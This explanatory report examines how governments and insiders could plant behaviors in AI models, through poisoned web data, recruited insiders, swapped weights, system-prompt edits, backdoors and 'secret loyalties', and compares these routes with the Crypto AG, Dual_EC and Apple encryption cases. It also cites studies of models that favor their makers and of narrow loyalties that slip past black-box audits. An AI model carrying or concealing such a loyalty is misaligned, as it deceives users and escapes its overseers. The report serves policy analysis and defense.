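# How Governments Can Plant Behaviors in AI Models, at Home and Abroad

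## What planting a behavior means and who can reach each training stage

A planted behavior is a tendency that someone deliberately puts into an AI model to serve a particular actor's interests. Most of the models at issue are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok. They learn from enormous quantities of text instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Governments have reason to care how these models behave because people ask chatbots political and historical questions, and officials use them at work. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on tampering with AI models, cites a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week.

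Suppose a ministry wants a popular chatbot to describe a disputed island as national territory. If the lab that makes the chatbot is in the ministry's own country, officials can order it to make the change. The lab's engineers then write training examples about the island, check the new answers and report back. This is compulsion, a legal duty, open or secret, that a state imposes on a company under its jurisdiction. If the lab is abroad, the ministry can't give it orders, so the country's intelligence service takes over. The service can publish web pages and hope the lab collects them, recruit a lab employee, or gain access to a company that supplies the lab with data. Each of these can lead to data poisoning, which means adding or altering training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. Users could get the same answer about the island as they would under compulsion,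 but the service has to work without the lab noticing and may never learn whether it succeeded.

### From web page to answer

Developers begin making a model by collecting text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* lists Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and other public datasets that include reference works and source code. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card describes a mix of public web text, public and private datasets, and text that other models generated. Anthropic also runs its own crawler, a program that collects web pages in bulk. Developers then filter the text. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*, for an older model, mentions removing duplicates and filtering for quality and safety. A well-written page with a political slant might pass such filters.

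In pre-training, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict the next fragment of a text. The training program repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve these predictions. Anyone who publishes on the open web may end up contributing text, so Banerjee and Aarne consider this stage relatively easy to attack from outside. They also call such an attack "spray and pray", because the outsider cannot control whether the text survives the filters, whether the lab selects it, or what the model learns from it. The attack may not need much text, since Anthropic researchers installed a simple backdoor in test models with 250 documents. Banerjee and Aarne also report a case from outside the laboratory. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone, placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek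 used to train its R1 model, and users could then get around the model's safety rules. This is still some way from making a model dependably give a chosen answer about an island.

A model fresh from pre-training does little well except continue text. Post-training shapes how it answers. Staff and contractors write example answers for it to imitate, then people or other models rate its attempts, and training pushes it toward answers that score well. Most of this material is private, so an attacker usually needs an insider, but Banerjee and Aarne note that some labs also train on ordinary users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They suspect that labs vet post-training data less strictly than web data because people are less likely to expect poisoned data from a colleague than from the web.

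In a follow-up essay of May 2026, *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee points out that a tendency planted in the middle of training has to survive everything the lab does afterwards. The end of training would be the best time to plant it, but labs keep updating their models after release, so training has no definite end.

At release the company copies the finished parameters to the servers that answer users. Somebody with enough access could substitute a doctored copy. Banerjee and Aarne want labs to guard against this by comparing digital fingerprints of the files. More people could plant a behavior in an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) includes people who retrain a published model for a special purpose, merge it with another, compress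 it, or maintain the software around it. He says the original developer has the broadest access.

Two further layers, the system prompt and web search, lie outside the model's parameters. The system prompt consists of standing instructions that the company places before every conversation. An employee can change it by editing a text file, without retraining the model. Many chatbots also search the web before they answer. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) describes a study by Convovo and Tapan Parikh of Cornell University in which Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, recommended the Republican in 92% of nearly 500 election races. Without web access, Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases. Much of the apparent partisanship seems to depend on what the search returns, and anyone who can influence search results has some influence over the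 answer without changing the model. The researchers also noticed extra instructions, invisible to the user, in some of Grok's requests.

Inside the company, the kind of access people have varies with rank. Senior executives can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. Junior engineers handle the data and the parameters directly, and, as Banerjee and Aarne observe, their work attracts less attention than an executive's decisions. Some contractors also have privileged access. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), even leading developers have acknowledged that they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a state's intelligence service.

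The amount of work required is part of what has held insiders back. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by the research group Forethought of how a few people might seize power with AI, ranked company executives first among likely culprits, ahead of government officials and foreign adversaries. It also judged that slipping a hidden loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed would be very difficult at that time, because it took so much technical labor. Banerjee expects attackers to hand that labor to AI systems that do research, which would reduce the number of colleagues who might notice. A ministry that openly orders the work doesn't need to hide it from the engineers who do it.

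### Three kinds of planted behavior

Banerjee and Aarne set aside sabotage, which only makes a model worse, and divide other planted behaviors into three kinds. The first is systematic ideological bias, a political slant that appears consistently in a model's answers, such as one in favor of the Chinese Communist Party. They worry about it least, because an evaluator can find it by asking many politically sensitive questions. Removing it is harder, because developers struggle to trace a slant back to particular documents among trillions of words, and people disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

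A basic backdoor is a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger might be a phrase, or signs that the model is working on a government's software, and the behavior might be writing insecure code. Without the trigger, the model acts normally, so ordinary testing can easily miss the backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne consider such backdoors already technically feasible.

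They reserve the term "sophisticated secret loyalty" for a model that schemes on an attacker's behalf across many situations, without waiting for a trigger. They judge that the models of the time lacked the intelligence, independence and situational awareness to do this, but that later models might soon have them. An attacker could use the same method as for a backdoor. They suggest that the same poisoned data that gives a weak model a slant could give a much stronger one something closer to a purpose.

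In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) say a model has a secret loyalty when it advances the interests of a specific actor, the principal, and nobody has disclosed this to the model's operators, auditors or users. The principal may be a hostile state, an executive at the lab or some other powerful party. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the paper, adds the condition that someone caused the loyalty intentionally. The definition excludes openly documented preferences, which Kwon and colleagues think public scrutiny and market pressure may be able to address. So the ministry's order about the island produces a planted behavior whether or not the order is public, but it can produce a secret loyalty only if the lab doesn't disclose it.

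Kwon and colleagues place secret loyalties on two scales, which measure how broadly the loyalty activates and how broadly the model then acts. Activation ranges from a single trigger that the attacker chose to a model that checks every conversation for a chance to help its principal. The actions range from one fixed act, such as making a set false statement, to whatever the model judges useful. A model that recites the ministry's sentence about the island when it sees a code word is narrow on both scales, while one that advises diplomats and slants its advice whenever the ministry stands to gain is broad on both.

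Whether secret loyalties are feasible therefore depends on whose definition one uses. The narrow kind already exists in laboratories. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes examples built at three model sizes. Auditors who could only question the models rarely found the loyalty, but checks of the training data reliably picked out the poisoned samples. The broad kind is still a forecast, and forecasts have changed. By May 2026 Banerjee thought that training a model to be loyal in the intended way was already possible or nearly so. He argued that the capacity to do catastrophic harm would follow once AI could automate AI research. He was least sure whether a model could hide its loyalty from a lab that monitors its reasoning.

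### Planted, inherited or accidental

A model can have a tendency that suits someone even though nobody planted it. It can inherit a bias from its training data, as when most of the available text on a subject comes from one side. It can also develop a habit by accident, from the way its training, instructions and tools combine.

The best-known puzzle of this sort involved Grok in July 2025. Willison (2025), a software developer, describes in his blog post *Grok* how he asked the new Grok 4 who it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and requested a one-word answer. The model's displayed reasoning showed it searching the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering "Israel". When Willison asked who "one" should support instead of who "you" support, Grok ran a general search and wrote a long comparison with a table. Another user saw Grok search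 for its own earlier statements and answer "Palestine".

Willison read Grok's system prompt, which Grok repeats on request, and found no instruction to consult Musk. The prompt called for sources representing all sides. He guessed that Grok looked up Musk's opinion when asked for its own because it had information that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. xAI gave much the same explanation a few days later. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) reported that xAI presented the behavior as a problem it had investigated and mitigated. xAI did this by adding a line to the system prompt, which left the model's parameters unchanged. The line told Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

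The evidence suggests the behavior was more likely accidental than planted. Someone who wanted to keep it secret would probably not have left the search visible, and changing one or two words would probably not have switched off a planted behavior. But xAI was explaining its own product, and outsiders could not inspect the training. One software architect told The Journal, in *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*, that the behavior seemed built into Grok's core and that he could not see how it had come about. Kwon and colleagues cite the episode in arguing that secret loyalties deserve attention. Even if nobody intended it, the episode shows what undisclosed deference to one man looks like in a commercial product.

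Grok also has a political slant that fits its owner's stated aim. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) covered about 148,000 texts by six models on Swedish political issues and found that only Grok stood well apart, on migration, crime and gender. Bastiaan Bruinsma, one of the researchers, noted that Elon Musk, who owns xAI, has said he wants the model to be closer to his own outlook. If xAI acted on that wish, the slant is deliberate, but Musk stated the aim publicly.

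Statistics can reveal a bias that no single conversation would show, without revealing its cause. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 unflattering news stories about those companies, then measured whether each company's models were more lenient toward their own maker. On a scale where 0 is impartial and 1 is total favoritism, xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Models from Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no clear effect. Finke and Casper offer three explanations, which may overlap. A company may have intended the favoritism, it may have caused it as a side effect (by training on its employees' writing, say), or the model may have formed its own goal of protecting its maker's reputation. Their data don't show which explanations are correct. *Value Leakage* (2026), which used different questions,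 found that Claude models favored Anthropic, GPT models were neutral and Gemini models were biased against their own maker, Google, which probably did not plant that bias.

### What to ask of a case

Cases as different as a secret court order and a network of propaganda sites can be compared by asking the same questions about each. The first is what changed, since an altered system prompt lasts until the next edit, while a change in the parameters is copied along with the model. The second is who had access to that stage, and whether they needed anyone's cooperation or silence.

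An outsider working through web pages has less control over the change than an engineer who can test the result and try again. Banerjee imagines an attacker who wants Claude to echo North Korea's framing only on Korean affairs, but who ends up with a model that praises authoritarian governments in general, which exposes the attack. He adds that experiments have so far shown little spillover of this kind.

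A developer trying to detect a planted behavior can examine training data, parameters and logs, while a customer can often only question the model. Detection is easier for someone who suspects a particular principal than for someone looking for anything odd. Banerjee estimates that about 25 principals deserve priority, including senior officials of rival states and the heads of AI companies.

A model's answers seldom show intent. An order, a contract, a recruited employee's messages or the poisoned data itself would be much stronger evidence. A model's country of origin is no substitute for such evidence, and Matsuoka refuses to count it as evidence of a backdoor at all. He grades evidence about attacks in four levels: an attack that researchers built and measured under controlled conditions; troubling behavior in a real product, with intent unproven; a confirmed malicious artifact or real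 compromise; and a hypothesis alone. Grok's searches for Musk's opinions would fall in the second level. Matsuoka drew up the levels partly so that nobody would mistake a backdoor that researchers put into their own copy of a model for proof that the vendor had put one there.

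## Crypto AG and Dual_EC: encryption weakened through vendors

Governments secretly altered commercial products decades before chatbots existed. The best-documented cases involve encryption. US agencies bought vendors, or paid or persuaded them to weaken their products, and customers abroad kept trusting those products. In some of these cases, the agencies' own papers have become public and show what the agencies intended, which is usually unclear with AI models.

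### A cipher company with secret owners

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, made the machines that many governments used to encrypt messages to their diplomats, soldiers and spies. Its founder, Boris Hagelin, had supplied US troops with a hand-cranked cipher machine during the Second World War. The fullest account of the company's later years is *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), a Washington Post article based on internal histories by the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service.

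In 1951, over dinner in Washington, Hagelin agreed to sell his most sophisticated machines only to countries the United States approved. Nobody was tampering with the machines yet, but other customers would get older, weaker models. The US would pay him up to $700,000 in advance for the lost sales.

That changed in the 1960s, when Hagelin needed outside help to replace gears with electronic circuits. An electronic cipher machine produces a long stream of random-looking characters and combines it with the message. Peter Jenks, an analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking service, realized that a well-designed circuit could produce a stream that looked random and endless but in fact repeated. Once the stream repeats, two stretches of message are combined with the same characters, and a codebreaker can compare the stretches to cancel those characters out. In 1967 Crypto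 launched the H-460, whose inner workings the NSA had designed completely. From then on the company made at least two versions of its products, secure ones for friendly governments and rigged ones for everyone else. The NSA still had to intercept the messages, but it could sometimes break in seconds messages that might otherwise have taken months.

In June 1970 the CIA and the BND agreed to buy Crypto AG for about $5.75 million, half each. A law firm in Liechtenstein hid the new owners behind shell companies and bearer shares, which don't require owners' names to be registered. Only one member of the new board knew of the CIA's involvement. Sales rose from 15 million Swiss francs in 1970 to more than 51 million in 1975. More than 120 countries used Crypto machines between the 1950s and the 2000s, among them Iran, India, Pakistan and Argentina. The Soviet Union and China suspected that the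 company had Western ties and never bought any. At times, including in the 1980s, Crypto machines accounted for roughly 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded.

The agencies told a few executives the secret and hid it from hundreds of employees, but engineers kept noticing weaknesses in the machines. One of them, Peter Frutiger, suspected that the company was working with German intelligence, and on trips to Damascus he apparently repaired the weaknesses in Syria's machines. The chief executive, Heinz Wagner, fired Frutiger in 1977 after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian messages. A year later Wagner hired Mengia Caflisch, an electrical engineer whom NSA officials considered "too bright to remain unwitting". She and a colleague tested one device and concluded that they could break it by comparing just 100 encrypted characters with the original text.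 She later designed an algorithm that the NSA worried it couldn't break. By the time executives found out, the factory had put it into 50 machines, which the company sold to banks to keep them away from governments.

The agencies recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor, in 1979 to quiet the research department. Every six weeks he met American and German cryptologists, agreed on changes with them and took the blueprints back to Crypto's engineers, who found it hard to argue with a man of his standing. According to the BND history, a rigged algorithm had to pass the usual statistical tests, and the flaw had to look like a mistake if anyone found it. When Argentina suspected in 1982 that its machines had helped Britain in the Falklands War, Widman flew to Buenos Aires and blamed an outdated speech scrambler, and Argentina kept buying from Crypto.

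Iran arrested a Crypto salesman, Hans Buehler, in 1992 and held him for nine months. He knew nothing about the rigging, but he came home suspicious and talked to Swiss journalists. Frutiger appeared anonymously on Swiss television in 1994, and the Baltimore Sun described the NSA's dealings with the company in 1995. At least half a dozen countries canceled or suspended their contracts, though Iran resumed buying almost immediately. The BND feared exposure and sold its share to the CIA for $17 million in 1993. The CIA continued the operation until 2018, when Crypto's assets went to two successor companies.

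The story was partly known for decades before the Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF published it in February 2020. Schneier (2020), in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA*, remarked that it wasn't really news that Crypto had been weakening its equipment for the Americans. The documents were new, and US and German officials did not dispute that they were genuine. People close to the operation wrote them and regarded it as a triumph, so the documents are better evidence of what the agencies did than of how much good came of it.

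### What the Swiss inquiry found

The Swiss parliament's committee for overseeing the intelligence services, known as the GPDel, opened an inquiry within days and questioned 32 current and former officials. Its report, *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), found that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 who owned the company and that it exported machines with breakable encryption. The service let the exports continue and collected technical details so that it could read the messages too. The Americans later agreed to give it what it needed. The committee concluded that the Swiss authorities therefore shared responsibility for what Crypto AG did. Philippe Bauer, a member of the committee, told Swissinfo that the eavesdropping had served the country, especially when Libya was holding Swiss hostages.

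The intelligence service also misled the police, telling them that it had no indication of foreign services behind Crypto AG. In 1994 federal police questioned Buehler and 20 other people connected with the company, but only two of them could describe any manipulation of the machines. The police closed their inquiry in 1995 without establishing who owned the company. In 2017 the head of the intelligence service refused even to accept a written note on the subject, and no defense minister learned the truth until 2019.

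The committee found no sign that Crypto had ever sold weak machines to the Swiss government. Swiss officials could examine the devices and influence their design, and the committee thought this was possible only because the manufacturer was in Switzerland. But a second firm, also based in Switzerland, did sell insecure equipment to the federal government, including its intelligence services. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), an English summary of the inquiry with added material, identifies the firm as Omnisec, citing the broadcaster SRF. It also describes Maximator, a secret code-breaking pact between France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Denmark. Its members shared Crypto's weakened algorithms with one another, so at least six countries could use a weakness that two agencies had paid for.

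### How Dual_EC worked

By the 2000s most encryption ran as software, and much of it followed public standards, so an agency that shaped a standard could affect many vendors' products at once. In 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a standard with four methods of generating random numbers, including Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual_EC), which the NSA had promoted. Encryption software needs random numbers to make secret keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys.

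Dual_EC uses an elliptic curve, a set of points that satisfy a particular equation. Mathematicians have a rule for adding two points on the curve to get a third. Adding s copies of a point P together gives a point written sP. A computer can calculate sP quickly even if s has 77 digits, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to find s from P and sP.

The standard fixes two points on the curve, P and Q, which everyone can see. The generator also keeps a secret number s, its hidden state, and repeats two steps:

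1. It calculates sP and takes the horizontal coordinate of that point as its new state, t.
2. It calculates tQ, takes the horizontal coordinate, drops the first 16 of its 256 bits and outputs the other 240.

An eavesdropper who sees the output should be unable to find t, because that would mean working backward from tQ. But suppose the eavesdropper knows a number d for which P = dQ. He tries all 65,536 possibilities for the 16 missing bits. About half of them correspond to points on the curve, and one of those points is tQ. He multiplies it by d:

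d(tQ) = t(dQ) = tP

The generator begins its next round by calculating tP, so the eavesdropper now has its next hidden state. He can check which of his guesses was right by comparing the output each one predicts with the next few bytes. He can then calculate all of the generator's output until it receives fresh randomness.

Someone who sees only P and Q can't find d, since that means solving the same problem of working backward. But whoever chooses the points can pick d first and use it to derive one point from the other. Cryptographers call a hidden weakness like this a backdoor. Unlike a backdoor in an AI model, it needs no trigger.

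Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained the problem in a short conference talk in August 2007. In their experiments, which used points they had chosen themselves, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the generator's internal state. They said that they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor, and that they didn't know whether the designer had been aware of the problem. The standard described how users could generate their own points, but products needed the official ones to get government certification.

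### RSA, NIST and Juniper

The warning had little effect for six years. In September 2013, newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (Bernstein and Lange, 2016) recounts that the reports described a program costing $250 million a year that aimed, among other things, to "insert vulnerabilities" into commercial systems and influence standards. The reports named Dual_EC as an example. NIST advised against using it the same month, dropped it from a draft of the standard in April 2014 and completed the withdrawal in June 2015.

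In December 2013, Reuters reported that the security company RSA had accepted $10 million from the NSA to make Dual_EC the default in BSafe, its toolkit for software developers. The default mattered because Dual_EC was much slower than the alternatives, and few developers would have chosen it themselves. RSA denied making a secret contract to put a generator it knew was flawed into its products. Both accounts could be true if RSA thought it was being paid for an ordinary favor to a government customer.

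Nobody has published the number d for NIST's points. In 2014 Stephen Checkoway and colleagues replaced those points with their own, for which they knew d, and recovered the keys of encrypted web connections. In one version of BSafe, this took only seconds. The experiment showed that the attack was practical. The evidence that the NSA had planned to use it comes from the leaked documents and the agency's role in promoting the standard.

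Outsiders can take over such a weakness, as happened at the network equipment maker Juniper. Its NetScreen firewalls, which companies and governments used to protect connections between offices, relied on Dual_EC with a Q of Juniper's own. In 2012 somebody got into Juniper's source code and replaced that Q with another. Dual_EC already had room for a backdoor, so changing this one constant was enough. The firewalls worked as before, but whoever had chosen the new Q, and so presumably knew the matching d, could decrypt the protected traffic. Juniper believed that a second generator was scrambling Dual_EC's output, but a programming error kept that generator from running. The company didn't discover the unauthorized code until December 2015, and its first repair only restored the old Q. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that investigators had linked the intrusion to hackers associated with the Chinese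 government, but the public evidence doesn't prove who the intruders were.

### The seeds that looked suspicious

After Dual_EC, people re-examined other things the NSA had given NIST. The most important were the NIST elliptic curves, published in 2000, which help secure much of the web. Valsorda (2026) explains in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* that the curves came from arbitrary starting numbers called seeds. A scrambling function turned each seed into part of the curve's equation. Nobody can steer the output of such a function, so the NSA couldn't have designed a particular curve and then found a seed to match. It could, however, have tried enormous numbers of seeds until one gave a curve with a weakness that only the NSA knew about. The agency never explained where the seeds came from.

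Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, considers the suspicion reasonable given what the NSA did with Dual_EC. From the start, though, researchers could write down exactly how an attacker would use d in Dual_EC, whereas the suspicion about the curves rested on an unexplained number and a class of weak curves that might not exist. Most specialists continued to trust the NIST curves.

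According to one story, Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician who died in 2023, made the seeds by scrambling a joke sentence like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", then forgot the sentence. People spent years trying to guess it, and Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, offered a bounty for the answer. In October 2026 an Anthropic team found the answer using an internal Claude model, which took less than half an hour. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) sums up the answer as "just timestamps". The NSA had started a standard random number generator from the computer's clock and tried successive outputs until one gave a valid curve. The seed for P-256, the most widely used curve, comes from the timestamp 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997. Valsorda wrote his own version of the procedure and got the published seeds.

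The result makes deliberate weakening very implausible because it limits how many seeds the NSA could have tried. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, or roughly 2^26. Valsorda generously allows that the NSA might have picked any second in 1997 and 1998 and any of the first 16 usable curves after it, which gives about 2^30 choices, or a billion. The best attack anyone had proposed, which Bernstein and Lange described in 2017, required searching 2^70 seeds, about a trillion times as many. However, the procedure gives roughly twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, and nobody has found out why it skipped the others.

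Publishing an innocent-looking recipe in advance might not have prevented the suspicion. *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015) imagines an official named Jerry who must supply a curve with supporting data that will satisfy the public, and it gives the NIST seeds as an example of such data. It also shows that a recipe based on familiar mathematical constants leaves many small decisions open, such as which constant to use and how to scramble it, so someone who tries enough combinations can still get a curve he wants.

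### How far the comparison with AI goes

The Crypto operation's structure would transfer easily to an AI company. A few executives knew about the operation, and one respected scientist, Widman, delivered designs that colleagues were in no position to refuse. In an AI lab, the equivalent of his blueprints might be a batch of training examples from a senior researcher. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that labs check post-training data less strictly when it comes from colleagues, much as Crypto's engineers deferred to Widman. But secrecy had limits in a company full of capable people. Frutiger and Caflisch could find the flaws because they understood how a cipher was supposed to work. An engineer at an AI lab can't tell what a model's parameters are for by inspecting them, and so might miss the kind of change Caflisch would have caught in a circuit diagram.

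Exclusive access is harder to compare. With Dual_EC, the secret was a number that the eavesdropper used in his own calculations on the traffic he collected, so he never had to reveal it. A model's backdoor can also depend on a secret. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) can give it a backdoor that nobody without the key can detect by querying it. But to use such a backdoor, the attacker has to put the trigger into the model's input, where the operator may log it. A model that favors its principal without a trigger avoids that problem, but any user who asks the right question can see the behavior.

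A rigged Crypto machine also gave customers less to notice than a chatbot would. It encrypted and decrypted correctly, and the harm happened out of their sight, when the NSA read the messages, whereas a chatbot that misdescribes an island has to do so in front of somebody. Planted insecure code is closer to the Crypto case, since the program may run properly and the flaw can pass for a programmer's mistake, as the BND wanted the flaws in its algorithms to do. Lamerton and Roger's auditors, who rarely found a narrow loyalty by questioning a model, were in much the same position as a Crypto customer running statistical tests.

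Other parties could also take over a weakness in a model. An intruder who found a lab's system for adjusting political answers might only need to change its examples, as Juniper's intruder only needed to change Q. Developers who build on an open-weight model may inherit a planted behavior without knowing it, or accidentally weaken it by training the model further. By contrast, no amount of use would have changed the relation between P and Q in Dual_EC. A model is therefore a less reliable tool for an intelligence service than a rigged cipher, at least until someone learns to plant behaviors that dependably survive retraining.

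Discovery came late in these cases mainly because the available clues led to little action. Crypto's customers had read press reports about the company by 1995, and developers had been able to read Shumow and Ferguson's slides since 2007. AI companies replace their models far more often than foreign ministries replaced cipher machines, so a planted behavior might be gone before an inquiry began, or it might pass into the next model if the company reused the same data.

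Switzerland's remedy was to buy from a domestic manufacturer whose devices it could inspect. Few governments can do the same for AI, because few countries have companies that build leading models. A government can at least test an open-weight model on its own computers, but having the parameters doesn't mean it understands them. Good records of where training data came from would help more. People distrusted NIST's curves for years because the seeds used to generate them were unexplained, and a record of how the NSA had produced those seeds might have prevented much of that distrust.

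The CIA and the BND had to buy Crypto AG because it was a foreign company that neither agency could command. When a vendor is based in a government's own country, a secret legal order like the one Britain gave Apple is a cheaper option.

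## Britain's secret order to Apple and the power to compel changes

In early 2025, newspapers reported that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to keep its customers' encrypted files readable. The order, called a technical capability notice, concerned access to data, not an AI model's answers. But it is the clearest recent example of a democracy secretly compelling a technology company to change a product, and governments might try to use the laws behind it, or similar laws in other countries, on an AI developer.

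### What a notice can require

The power comes from the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. *Part 9 Miscellaneous and general provisions* of the Act lets the Home Secretary give a notice to a telecommunications operator, even one abroad, if she considers it necessary and proportionate. A Judicial Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees surveillance powers, must approve her decision. The notice obliges the company to build or keep the means to help when an agency later presents a warrant, but it doesn't itself authorize any spying.

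*The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018* (2018) limit what the Home Secretary can demand by listing every obligation a notice may contain. A company may have to intercept messages within one working day of receiving a warrant, for as many as one in 10,000 of its British users at once. Companies that serve 10,000 people or fewer are exempt from the interception duties. A company may also have to remove encryption that it applied itself, where that is reasonably practicable, and warn the government before it changes its services. The Home Office stresses in its *Notices regime code of practice (accessible)* (2025) that a company doesn't have to remove encryption in advance, but must stay able to remove it. That makes little difference for end-to-end encryption, where only the users hold the keys, because a company that can remove the encryption on request must have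 some way of getting the keys.

The company and its staff may not reveal a notice's existence or contents without the Home Secretary's permission. They must comply with the notice, and she can seek an injunction if they don't. The company can first send the notice back to her for review, during which she must consult a Judicial Commissioner and a board of technical experts. The company needn't comply during the review, but it may not make changes that would reduce its ability to help. Under Part 9, each notice expires after two years unless the government renews it.

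The same part of the Act contains a much vaguer power, the national security notice. It can require an operator in the United Kingdom to take whatever steps the Home Secretary considers necessary for national security, and anything the operator does to comply is lawful under the Act. No regulations list the permitted steps. The Home Office gives modest examples, such as routing a message along a safer path or keeping a pool of trusted staff, but in its code of practice it declines to provide a full list, saying that technology changes and that a list would hinder the agencies.

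### The order to Apple

Apple normally holds keys to the files customers store on iCloud, so it can open an account when it receives a warrant. Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting, leaves the keys for most of this data on the customer's devices. On February 7, 2025, the Washington Post reported that the Home Secretary had served a notice on Apple in January. According to the article, as summarized in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (Singh and Johnson, 2025), the notice demanded a blanket capability to view fully encrypted material, including in other countries.

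Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection from Britain that month and challenged the order in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance. New British users have been unable to turn the setting on since. Apple has told existing users that they will have to turn it off to keep their accounts, though it had set no deadline by November 2026, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). Apple says it has never built a backdoor or master key and never will. But without the setting, Apple once again holds the keys to British accounts. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) concludes that Apple appears to have effectively complied by withdrawing the setting. The withdrawal changed nothing for customers elsewhere, so it could not have satisfied the worldwide demand that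 the Washington Post described.

American politicians objected mainly to that worldwide reach. Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, wrote that forcing Apple to create a way into Americans' data would be an "egregious violation" of their privacy. President Trump told The Spectator that the demand was the sort of thing you hear about with China. In July 2025, a British official told the Financial Times that the Home Office would basically have to back down. On August 19, Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data.

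Six weeks later the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September. Privacy International, a campaign group also suing the government, believes it covers only British users. Two senior British figures told the newspaper that Washington was no longer pressing the British government to rescind it. American pressure therefore seems to have narrowed the demand without ending it, although neither government has published a text that would confirm this. Keenan and Basri (2026), in *The Ticker Tape*, infer that the government either withdrew and reissued the first notice or substantially modified it.

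The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim, citing a change of circumstances. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor* reports that Apple would not tell reporters at the time whether it planned to challenge the revised order. Apple still couldn't offer the setting in Britain. It brought a second claim in July 2026.

### What the tribunal made public

The Home Office at first wanted to keep even the existence of the lawsuit secret. It asked the tribunal not to list the first hearing, in March 2025, but the judges refused, calling a wholly secret hearing "a truly extraordinary step". In April they allowed Apple's name and the subject of the case to be published, but would not say whether the newspapers were right about the notice.

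The government stuck to its policy of neither confirming nor denying such orders for another 19 months. Officials have to apply the policy consistently, because if they denied only false stories, their silence would confirm the true ones. Other authorities accepted the policy, including Britain's information regulator, the ICO. Its decision on a freedom-of-information request, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), let the Home Office refuse to say whether it held information about the notice.

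On November 19, 2026, the three judges now hearing the case confirmed that the Home Secretary had given Apple a notice (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). British courts usually accept ministers' assessments of what would harm national security, unless they are irrational or legally flawed. In this case, however, the judges found that the government had broken its own policy. They inferred that ministers, senior officials or political advisers had authorized the briefings in which "Home Office sources" confirmed the story to newspapers. The Home Office said it had investigated and found no source, but it gave no details of the investigation (Administrative Court Blog, *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press*, 2026). It also produced no assessment showing that the disclosures of April 2025 had done damage.

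The government had also let Apple brief the US Attorney General, the Vice President and their staffs, but had forbidden it to discuss the details with Congress. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* that the judges noted anyone could get the answer by typing the question into Google's chatbot. According to Keenan and Basri, no British court had previously confirmed a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes.

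The contents of the notice remain secret, and the tribunal has not ruled on whether it is lawful. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Apple has five grounds of challenge, and the tribunal can decide two of them entirely in public. One is whether the power covers interception outside the United Kingdom. The other is whether the government can use it to regulate how much security a company offers its customers, which would affect far more companies than Apple. The government told Martin that Apple had helped the police and intelligence agencies for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so".

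Apple's case became public because people told a newspaper about it. The tribunal could confirm the story only after journalists had reported it and Apple had sued, which a smaller company might not have done.

### Australia's ban on "systemic weakness"

Australia passed a similar law, the Assistance and Access Act, in December 2018. It lets agencies ask a company for voluntary help, order it to use abilities it already has, or, through the Attorney-General, order it to build new ones. As in Britain, an order to build something is called a "technical capability notice". The law covers almost anyone who provides an electronic service with users in Australia, and anyone who develops or updates the software for it.

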